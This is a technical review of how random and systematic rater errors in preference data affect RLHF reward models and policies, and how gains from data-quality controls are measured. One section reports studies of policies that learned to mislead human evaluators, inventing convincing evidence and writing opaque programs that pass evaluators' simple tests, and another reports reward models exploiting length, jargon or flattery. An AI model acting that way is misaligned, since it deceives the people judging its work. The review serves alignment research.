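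The same researchers tried a milder corruption, moving labels one level up or down the scale at random. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average was 0.846, slightly above the result with no added errors. This kind of shift never turns a win into a loss, because "slightly better" can become "better" or a tie but not "slightly worse". A rater who consistently writes "much better" where others would write "better" doesn't turn wins into losses either. The training method also learns how large a reward gap each level stands for, so if all the raters exaggerate, it can move those cut-offs without changing the rewards. A shift towards whichever response appears first, however, would turn ties into wins.

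The results with shifted labels also suggest how much these scores vary by chance. The average was 0.808 with 75% of labels shifted and 0.846 with 100%, and there is no obvious reason why shifting fewer labels would do more harm. The drop from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% random labels is about the same size, so it is weak evidence of damage. The drop at 50% is stronger evidence and appears on both test sets.

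### Errors that were already there

These experiments flip labels in datasets that already contain an unknown number of mistakes. In HH-RLHF, researchers and raters agreed on 63% of pairs. If both made independent errors at the same rate, about 25% of the labels were already wrong. In a separate experiment, the 50 people Wu recruited agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. Shen and colleagues also suspect label errors in HH-RLHF, because its probabilities collapsed towards 0.5 sooner than those for some other datasets.

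If the existing errors are also random, the two rates combine like this:

$$1 - 2\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = (1-2\varepsilon_{\text{existing}})(1-2\varepsilon_{\text{added}})$$

If 25% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, an experiment that flips 30% of the labels at random produces a dataset with 40% wrong labels. The "clean" reward model in the comparison is still trained on data with 25% wrong labels, so the experiment can't show how much removing those errors would improve a reward model.

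Wrong labels in the test set also make held-out accuracy understate the damage. Suppose 25% of the test labels are wrong, independently of the reward model's mistakes. A perfect reward model would then score 75%, and each point of accuracy a model lost would lower its score by only half a point. Wu's fall of 0.9 points would be a fall of 1.8 points against correct labels, which is still small.

### Real mistakes gather on close pairs

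Raters rarely make mistakes when choosing between a correct answer and nonsense, but they often do when choosing between two decent summaries. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that the chance of a correct label is 50% when two responses are equally good and rises with the gap between them. The paper bases this assumption on psychological research and doesn't measure it in preference data, but the assumption fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that raters agreed less on harder comparisons.

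On this view, a rater's error rate depends on the responses as much as on the rater. In a worked example from Sun and colleagues, both responses come from the same model, their quality follows a bell curve, and a rater gets 67% of the labels right. If the variance in quality were ten times larger, the same rater would get 84% right without being any more careful.

Mistakes on close pairs needn't break the Bradley–Terry model. If the chance of a correct label is $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true reward gap and $\beta$ here measures the rater's skill, the data still fit the model exactly, with every reward multiplied by $\beta$. Less skilled raters therefore shrink all the learned gaps in proportion, whereas random flips cap the gaps and shrink large ones more than small ones.

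Sun and colleagues simulated raters like these at error rates from 5% to 38%, with 40,000 labels each time, and used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses. Bradley–Terry reward models did better than a simpler classifier when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but their performance fell more as errors increased.

Wu compared mistakes on close and clear pairs by swapping either the 30% of labels with the smallest reward margins or the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close ones nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models. The smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs, against 23% after Wu swapped the clear ones. Real mistakes also tend to fall on close pairs, but the test is harsher than real labeling. Wu swapped every pair in the close group, so the reward model learned the wrong order, whereas raters who can't tell two responses apart still label half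 of such pairs correctly.

### Are policies more fragile than reward models?

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, simulated the raters to avoid starting with labels that already contained unknown errors. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, so they knew the correct label for every pair. They then corrupted the labels at rates from 5% to 50% and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter policy on summaries and on dialogue. They measured the win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the trained policy's response above the starting model's response.

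When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 points of error lowered the policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat its starting model more than half the time with 45% wrong labels, but at 50% training made it worse. The loss of information in the labels explains most of this pattern. A set of 10,000 labels is worth 3,600 correct ones if 20% are wrong and 1,600 if 30% are wrong, which may still be enough, but only 100 if 45% are wrong.

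Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error: random flips, errors that become more likely as the gap between two scores narrows, and random noise added to the scores before comparing them. At the same overall error rate, they found no significant difference in harm. They also tried discarding pairs with a small gap according to the large reward model, which at one setting left fewer than half of the pairs. This improved the policy when errors were concentrated in close pairs, but not when flips were random, because random flips were just as common among the clear pairs that remained. So a developer who wants to filter needs some idea of where the errors are. The filter also used the same scores that defined the correct labels, and real developers have no scores that accurate.

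Gao and colleagues tried two other ways to protect the policy, raising the penalty for moving away from the starting model and increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Neither helped in general, and higher dropout clearly did harm.

A loss of 20 or 30 points in win rate is not directly comparable to the small drops in accuracy that reward models showed. Accuracy counts correctly ordered pairs, many of which are close. Win rate compares whole policies, so a small but consistent improvement can win most comparisons. When *Learning Where It Matters* measured a DPO policy by accuracy instead, with the log-ratio as the reward, the policy scored 63.3% without added flips, 62.9% at 20% and 57.0% at 40%, which made it seem about as robust as a reward model.

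There is still reason to expect some additional damage to the policy. When a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of many responses, a single overrated response can spoil the choice. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the corrupted reward models to pick among them. The benefit over picking at random shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%, yet every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Wu judged the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the test measures distance from that model, not from what people want. Accuracy had also fallen to chance at 50% swaps, so the loss of the benefit there doesn't show that policies get worse before accuracy does.

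Smaller reward gaps can't explain Wu's result, because picking the best response depends only on the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, the size of the rewards matters too. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the policy changes less. A developer can fix that by lowering $\beta$. But random flips shrink large gaps more than small ones, and no single value of $\beta$ can restore the difference between a bad response and a terrible one.

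To find out whether policies are more fragile than reward models, researchers would have to train one of each on the same flipped labels and test both against the same independent standard. Gao and colleagues trained policies without a separate reward model, while Shen and colleagues trained only reward models.

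## What systematic rater errors do to a reward model and a policy

Random label flips shrink the better response's majority among raters but don't reverse it. A systematic error favours some feature of a response, so it can give the worse response the majority, and collecting more labels doesn't correct it.

### A bonus for the wrong feature

Suppose raters have a weakness for friendliness. They judge the content of each response as before, but add a bonus $b$ to any friendly response, even when the friendliness makes it no better. Let $f(x,y)$ be 1 if the response is friendly and 0 if it isn't. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ becomes

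$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\Delta + b\,[f(x,y_1) - f(x,y_2)]\big)$$

With enough data, the reward model learns $r + b\,f$ instead of $r$, the reward the developer wanted. Random flips can be detected because they stop the data from fitting the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The bonus $b\,f$ causes no such misfit, since $r + b\,f$ is itself a valid reward function.

If a friendly response has a true reward 0.5 lower than a plain one, 38% of raters would choose it when they give no bonus for friendliness. A bonus of 1 changes the difference from −0.5 to 0.5, so 62% choose the friendly response and the order reverses. Flipping 20% of the labels at random would only raise the 38% to 43%, and the plain response would still be preferred.

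With 100 votes on this pair, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is half a point. The larger sample gives the developer a more precise estimate of how many raters prefer the worse response, but the share is still 62%. Held-out accuracy doesn't expose the error either if the same raters label the test set. On pairs like this one, a reward model with the bonus will match 62% of their labels, while a model that scored responses by their true rewards would match only 38%.

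Only the part of the bonus that raters share has this effect. If half the raters add 1 for friendliness and the other half subtract 1, about 40% choose the friendly response, so the plain one still ranks higher.

A shared bonus also tends to raise agreement. The table shows how often two independent raters would agree on three kinds of pair, each with one friendly and one plain response.

| True advantage of the friendly response | Choose it, no bonus | Agreement, no bonus | Choose it, bonus of 1 | Agreement, bonus of 1 |
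|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 53% | 62% | 53% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 73% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 82% | 70% |
| Average | 50% | 52% | 72% | 61% |

Average agreement rises by 9 points because the raters now have something easy to agree on. In the first row, agreement stays at 53% even though the majority now prefers the other response. A bonus can also lower agreement when it opposes a large difference in quality. If the friendly response is worse by 3, a bonus of 1 cuts agreement from 91% to 79%. The increase therefore comes from close pairs, where a small bonus can also decide the outcome.

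### Why the policy makes the error larger

If two responses are equally good but one is friendly, the formula for the optimal policy implies that training multiplies the odds of the friendly one by $\exp(b/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty.

Suppose the starting model gives the friendly response 10% of the time and the plain one otherwise, and the reward bonus for friendliness is 1. After training to the optimum, the friendly share is 23% if $\beta$ is 1, 45% if $\beta$ is 0.5 and 94% if $\beta$ is 0.2. The raters preferred the friendly response in 73% of such pairs, so a moderate preference in the labels can become near-constant behavior in the policy. Raising $\beta$ limits this shift, but it also limits improvements in the true reward by the same factor.

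Many features also vary in degree. A policy can produce longer or more flattering responses than any the raters saw, and the reward model may keep raising the score past the point where the raters would have started to dislike the extra length or flattery.

### Confident answers and missed mistakes

Raters seem to be more lenient toward confident writing. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers scored 1,500 outputs for overall quality, and another marked errors such as false claims. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates.

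The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and more of them when the writing was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in the uncertain outputs than in outputs with no instruction about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer in the uncertain ones. The researchers were labelling outputs to test their own hypothesis, and they say their labels are not strictly unbiased.

Ordinary quality controls revealed few problems. In the first part of the study, which used a similar setup, every worker had a 100% approval rating from earlier tasks. The researchers included attention checks in which one of the two responses answered a different prompt, and workers scored that response lower more than 97% of the time. Hosking and colleagues call the workers' agreement about factual errors good, at 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance.

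In the attention checks, workers also marked the misplaced responses as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They had apparently decided that the response was bad and then found faults to match. When a response did contain a factual error, the error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, but good responses may simply sound more assertive. The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. But the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this result preliminary.

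### Could working conditions create a shared bias?

When raters work for the same company, on the same schedule and with the same upsetting material, their judgments might shift in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained strain makes raters favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. They also describe a way to audit models for signs of this bias.

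As an illustration, suppose strained raters supply 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. The overall preference for that response in an evenly matched pair then rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the validating response 0.12 more reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this small difference multiplies the policy's odds of giving the validating response by about 3.3.

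Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also calculate that when judgements have a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200 raters, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the three-point shift harder to estimate but doesn't enlarge it.

The paper measures none of this in preference raters. Most evidence of the strain comes from content moderators and people who label unsafe material, and the paper acknowledges there is little direct evidence about people who compare responses. Its planned pilot would test measures of emotional style on three versions of Tulu 3, an open model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the new comparisons used in Tulu's preference training, so even a clear result would not show how fatigue or distress affects human raters. A direct test would check whether raters come to prefer validating responses as they see more distressing material.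 Outsiders can't run it because it needs records that only the developers and their contractors hold.

### Reward models that exaggerate a preference

A reward model can learn to favor features that its raters never meant to reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Ordinary responses are a poor test of any one feature because they often differ in several ways at once. A longer response, for instance, may also contain more facts.

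The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each response to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites, leaving out the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They made 100 pairs per feature and collected three human judgements per pair. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge.

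They then tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Their choices were closest to people's on lists, which both favored.

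The 39.4% isn't an error rate, because the human majorities were unreliable. The researchers measured agreement by counting a 3–0 vote as 100% and a 2–1 vote as 67%. Three people tossing coins would average 75% on this measure, or slightly less if they sometimes declared a tie. Agreement was 72% for length and 74% for flattery, so three different people could easily have reversed many of those votes. The totals are more informative, since random voting is unlikely to give the longer version only a third of the majorities.

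The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, labellers chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none, and the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. Jargon may often accompany expertise, and a reward model that recognises expertise poorly can learn to reward the jargon instead. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. But the people in the experiment hadn't labelled the training data, so some of the gap could be a difference in taste between the two groups.

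Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the bonus with counterfactual training pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept that response as rejected. They then trained the reward models further on between 500 and 1,000 new pairs per feature, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary ones mixed in. Conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but most of the improvement came from two features:

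| Feature | Change in conflict with people (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The last three changes could be due to chance. If the increase for lists is real, it happened because the reward models' preference for lists already roughly matched people's, so training against lists overcorrected. A developer needs to know the size and direction of a bonus before trying to remove it. RewardBench scores barely changed, which suggests the repair did little damage elsewhere. However, the test pairs came from the same kind of GPT-4o rewriting as the training pairs, and the researchers didn't train a policy, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit would reach users.

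### The summaries that copied

In an early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a shortcut that raters took when judging summaries carried over to the policy. The researchers used 60,000 human labels to train a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the model was mostly copying, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Raters slightly preferred the even cruder method of copying the first three sentences.

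The researchers told raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is usually true to the source, and a rater can check for copying much faster than for accuracy. The researchers concluded that some raters were probably using copying as a shortcut. Copying was a useful sign of accuracy, but not of the other qualities the researchers wanted. By their count, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

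The researchers blamed quality control for missing it. Raters were labelling while the policy trained, so by the time a check identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. One warning sign was that, when choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the raters only 46%.

In their 2020 follow-up study, Stiennon and colleagues supervised raters much more closely, with the paid training and feedback described earlier. They also used larger models, with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters instead of 774 million. Raters compared two summaries instead of choosing among four, and labelled in large batches between rounds of training. Reinforcement learning started from a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries.

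That new starting point could have reduced copying by itself. When the researchers tried it in the earlier study, with the same labelling operation, the share of whole sentences copied from Reddit posts fell from 71% to 6%. Accuracy also fell, to 11 summaries out of 30. Closer supervision may well have helped, but comparing the two studies can't show by how much.

### Do policies learn to fool people?

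When a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes, it can produce responses that fool people too, which is more worrying than responses people can see are bad. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this with questions about long stories and with programming problems, both of which have known answers. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters using PPO, then asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for a question and ten for a program.

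For the questions, they used one reward model trained on general chat preferences and another trained on human judgements of this kind of argument. They had too few human judgements of the programs to train a reward model. Their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the reward went to any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitates a hurried rater's check but uses no labels from raters.

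People approved the outputs more often after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, rose sharply:

| Task and reward | False positives before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
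| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenge the story-question results. They examined the code and found that the reward models never received the story, so the reward couldn't depend on whether an answer was correct. The policy received only the story's opening, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly. When they reran the experiment, the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

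They then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations, so they haven't shown that their corrected policy avoids misleading people.

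*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argued that shortening inputs is common in practice, and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to read it. The second argument has some merit, since many raters judge answers without checking the source. But even a hurried rater can check it occasionally, which these reward models couldn't do. In the formula above, the setup removed correctness from $r$ and left the policy with little to improve except $b\,f$. The original results are better evidence of what happens when a reward can't depend on the truth than of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models.

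The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which may have encouraged dense programs. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### Finding an error that every rater shares

Comparing raters can't reveal a bonus they all share, because raters who wrongly add $b$ for friendliness produce the same labels as raters who correctly apply a standard in which friendliness is worth $b$. Voting makes the resulting errors more common. If 62% of raters prefer the wrong response, a majority of three will prefer it 68% of the time. If raters add bonuses of different sizes, comparing them will identify the unusual raters, who may be the ones who are right.

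The problem appears in real data from the study by Wen and colleagues, where programming evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program worked.

To find a shared error, the developer needs a comparison with something other than the same raters' opinions:

- Expert checks: someone with more time or knowledge judges a sample of the same pairs. This is how Hosking and colleagues found the missed factual errors. Experts can share the raters' habits, and in the summarisation project the low agreement with researchers was a warning that didn't identify the cause.
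- Fact-checking: the developer looks up claims, runs code or compares answers with a key. This is the most independent check, but it only covers qualities that have a checkable answer. It would catch a false statement in a friendly response and miss an unnecessary paragraph.
- Counterfactual pairs: raters choose between two versions of a response that differ only in one feature. If 73% choose the friendly version when the content is the same, the bonus for friendliness is about 1. The same pairs can be run through the reward model to see whether it has learned a larger bonus than the raters gave.

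Of these checks, only counterfactual pairs measure $b$ directly, but the developer has to guess which feature to test, and a rewrite that adds friendliness may accidentally drop a fact. The pairs also can't show whether the bonus is a mistake, because some users want a friendly answer, and for them a moderate bonus belongs in the true reward.

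## How the benefit of a quality control is measured

To find out whether a quality control helped, a developer can train one reward model on the controlled data and another on the original data, then compare their held-out accuracy. If the developer also applied the control to the test set, this comparison can show a large gain even when the two reward models are equally good.

### False gains from the test set

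Suppose a reward model ranks a share $a$ of the test pairs correctly, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes. The model scores a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\varepsilon$$

A reward model with a true accuracy of 85% scores 67.5% on a test set where 25% of the labels are wrong, and 81.5% where 5% are wrong. Cleaning the test set therefore raises measured accuracy by 14 points without any change to the model.

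The false gain can also hide a loss. If the control lowers the reward model's true accuracy from 85% to 80%, the new model scores 77% on the cleaned test set. That looks like a 9.5-point improvement over the old model's 67.5% on the uncleaned test set.

If the reward model has learned the raters' habits, its mistakes aren't independent of theirs, and correcting the test labels can lower its score. Suppose 25% of pairs have wrong labels, and the model is wrong on 15% of all pairs, all of them among those mislabeled pairs. It then agrees with 90% of the labels, and its score falls to 85% when the labels are corrected.

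Dropping contested pairs from the test set makes the test easier. A reward model that is right on 95% of easy pairs and 65% of hard ones scores 80% on an equal mix, but 95% once the hard pairs are gone. Dropping them also removes the cases the control was most likely to affect. If training without contested pairs cut the model's accuracy on hard comparisons from 65% to 55%, the easier test set would show no change.

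Some public test sets leave out disputed cases too. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) ignores votes for a tie when calculating accuracy. For its factuality questions, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) kept a response only if two language models independently agreed on whether it was accurate. These exclusions don't favour one reward model over another the way changing the test set between models does, but readers can learn little from the scores about disputed pairs.

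### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison that avoids these problems, and a few others, has six parts:

- One untouched test set: the developer sets the test pairs aside before applying the control, and tests every reward model on the same ones.
- An independent standard: an untouched test set still contains the raters' errors, which make real gains look smaller and give credit to a reward model that shares the raters' habits. A second test with expert labels or checkable answers avoids this.
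- Equal training size: a control that drops 30% of pairs also leaves the reward model with less to learn from. When Malik and colleagues trained on only part of two preference datasets, performance fell.
- A random-removal baseline: the developer removes the same number of pairs at random and trains a reward model on the rest.
- Several seeds: the same data gives a slightly different reward model each time, depending on the random seed. The developer repeats the training to see how large these differences are.
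- A policy-level outcome: the developer trains policies with the competing reward models and compares their responses.

Measuring the benefit of a control that removes pairs requires comparisons with both the random-removal baseline and the full, uncontrolled dataset. If a reward model trained on the controlled data outperforms one trained on the randomly reduced data, the control removed pairs that were worse than average. That model can easily still fail to outperform one trained on the full dataset, but if it does, removing the pairs was worth the loss of data.

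Trying several versions of a control and reporting the best one also creates a false gain. If four versions are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, the best score will average about one standard deviation above the mean. The developer should choose the version using separate data or make the same number of attempts with the uncontrolled data.

Even with one version, a measured accuracy of 67.5% on 1,000 test pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so detecting a small gain requires a larger test set as well as more seeds.

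### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

Training policies is expensive, so many comparisons evaluate only the reward model. Frick and colleagues tested how much these comparisons miss by training a policy with each of nine public reward models and asking people to judge the results. They call their set of tests Preference Proxy Evaluations.

Researchers used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the responses. Its highest-scoring response became the chosen response in a preference pair, and a response from a randomly selected rank became the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on these pairs produced nine policies. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on these policies and some unmodified Llama models.

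In a study by Frick and colleagues, the best predictor of a policy's success was how often its reward model agreed with individual human votes on other models' responses, with an overall correlation of 0.77. The reward model's ability to rank 20 chat models correctly predicted almost nothing. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the policies' results, but the researchers had picked reward models that did well on it, and the narrow range of scores may have distorted the correlation.

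The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain. With nine reward models, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and it comes from a search through many measures. Much of the correlation also depends on two reward models, both called Athene and developed by some of the researchers who worked on the study. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the study, lists each model's accuracy on hard prompts. These accuracies have a correlation of 0.71 with the policies' scores, but only 0.28 without the two Athene models, though seven models are too few to say much either way.

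The same figures show why an independent standard matters. A baseline that favours longer responses agreed with 59.8% of the human votes on hard prompts, a higher share than three of the nine reward models did. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, it chose the correct one only 46% of the time. One of those three reward models, Llama-3-OffsetBias, chose the correct answer 64% of the time and produced the fourth-best policy.

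Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the policy's success better than its average result did. A control that raises average accuracy but makes the reward model worse at one kind of prompt could therefore harm the policy.

How much accuracy matters also depends on how the developer uses the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates several responses and the reward model picks one, without further training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to questions about maths, coding and other subjects. The models' scores on RewardBench 2, which provides several candidate responses per prompt, had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked.

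The link was much weaker when the researchers used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable DPO model. Within that range, a quality control could add several points to a reward model's accuracy without improving the policy. But the researchers reported the best checkpoint across various settings for each reward model, which may have hidden some differences.

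Some reward models with higher scores did worse in PPO. The policy was a version of Tulu 3, which builds on Llama 3.1, and reward models that started from Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 often failed to improve it. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. A developer who compares two quality controls should therefore start both reward models from the same model, preferably one closely related to the policy.

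In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing label quality. They trained ten reward models on the same dataset with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the truth and measured what share of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it was optimized against one of the others. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

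Reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies. The study used PPO without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the policies had more freedom to exploit the reward models' mistakes. The ten reward models also shared a starting point and most of their training data, so the one used as ground truth may have shared errors with the others.

### When the most accurate reward model isn't the best

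Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, go further and claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers, for between 2 and 5,730 steps. The factuality models ranged from 64% to 77% accuracy. They then used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older Google language model. The best policies came from reward models in the middle of the accuracy range.

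This is weak evidence that accuracy does harm. The three other reward models that scored the policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models in the experiment. Each task also had many reward models of middling accuracy and only one that was the most accurate, so the best policy would often come from a middling one by chance alone. Accuracy varied with training time, so something else that changes during training could also explain the result.

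*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) gives a more convincing reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, but reinforcement learning also uses the gap between the scores. Suppose a policy usually gives one of two responses, with true rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 ranks them correctly, but training on those scores will hardly change the policy.

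They measure the gaps with reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two responses drawn independently from the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as $\mathrm{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Multiplying every reward by the same number also changes the variance, so they put all reward models on a common scale in their experiments.

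The experiment to test the theory used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and relabelled UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, with it. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and responses from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A sixth ranked responses in the same order as ArmoRM but with smaller gaps between their scores.

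| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Over three training runs, the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on UltraFeedback correlated at −0.51. The researchers warn that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with improvement, and that their set included an artificial model designed to be accurate but raise reward slowly. They also found that in longer training, policies trained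 with imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It still suggests that a test set should include responses from the policy being trained. Wen, Lou and colleagues found no consistent advantage in including them, perhaps because their reward models differed in their label errors rather than in the kind of responses they were trained on.

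A quality control might therefore help a policy even if the reward model's accuracy stays the same. Removing random flips, for example, could restore the reward gaps they had shrunk and speed up training. Razin and colleagues didn't test this. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes the broader point that accuracy counts every reward error as harmful, although errors affect training in different ways.

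### Win rates and ties

At the policy level, the usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the new policy's response to the old one's. If the judge can't declare a tie, or each tie counts as half a win, two equally good policies each have a win rate of 50%.

The win-tie rate counts every tie as a success for the new policy. Yeh and Li use it, along with scores from a separate reward model, in PrefCleanBench, their benchmark of data-cleaning methods. If a share $t$ of comparisons are ties, two equally good policies each have a win-tie rate of $(1+t)/2$ against the other. With 30% ties, a win-tie rate of 65% therefore means no effect.

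The win-tie rate is the same as 100% minus the loss rate, so it says nothing about how often the new policy wins. All three of these invented results have a win-tie rate of 65%:

| Wins | Ties | Losses | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 35% | Better |
| 35% | 30% | 35% | No different |
| 15% | 50% | 35% | Worse |

Judges also make errors, and random errors pull a win rate towards 50%, by the same formula as for a noisy test set. If the new policy's response is really better on 60% of prompts and the judge is wrong 30% of the time, the measured win rate is 54%.

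A judge's systematic errors can make a policy win comparisons even if it hasn't improved. Human judges may reward length or confidence, and language models acting as judges may also favour whichever response comes first. Showing each pair in both orders helps only with the order bias. The risk is greatest if the same model also cleaned the training labels, because the policy trained on those labels has learned to produce responses that judge rates highly.

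### Scores from a gold reward model

Researchers can also score each policy's responses with a "gold" reward model that was not used in training, and compare the average scores. This is practical for thousands of responses. In a simulation like that of Razin and colleagues, the gold model also supplies the correct labels.

Outside a simulation, a gold reward model has errors like any other reward model. ArmoRM agreed with only 60.6% of the human votes on hard prompts in LMArena's table. ArmoRM can still serve as a consistent target in a simulation, but a higher ArmoRM score doesn't guarantee that people will like the responses more. If the gold model was trained on the same data as the reward model under test, both may overrate the same feature, and the policy's score will rise as it exploits their shared error.

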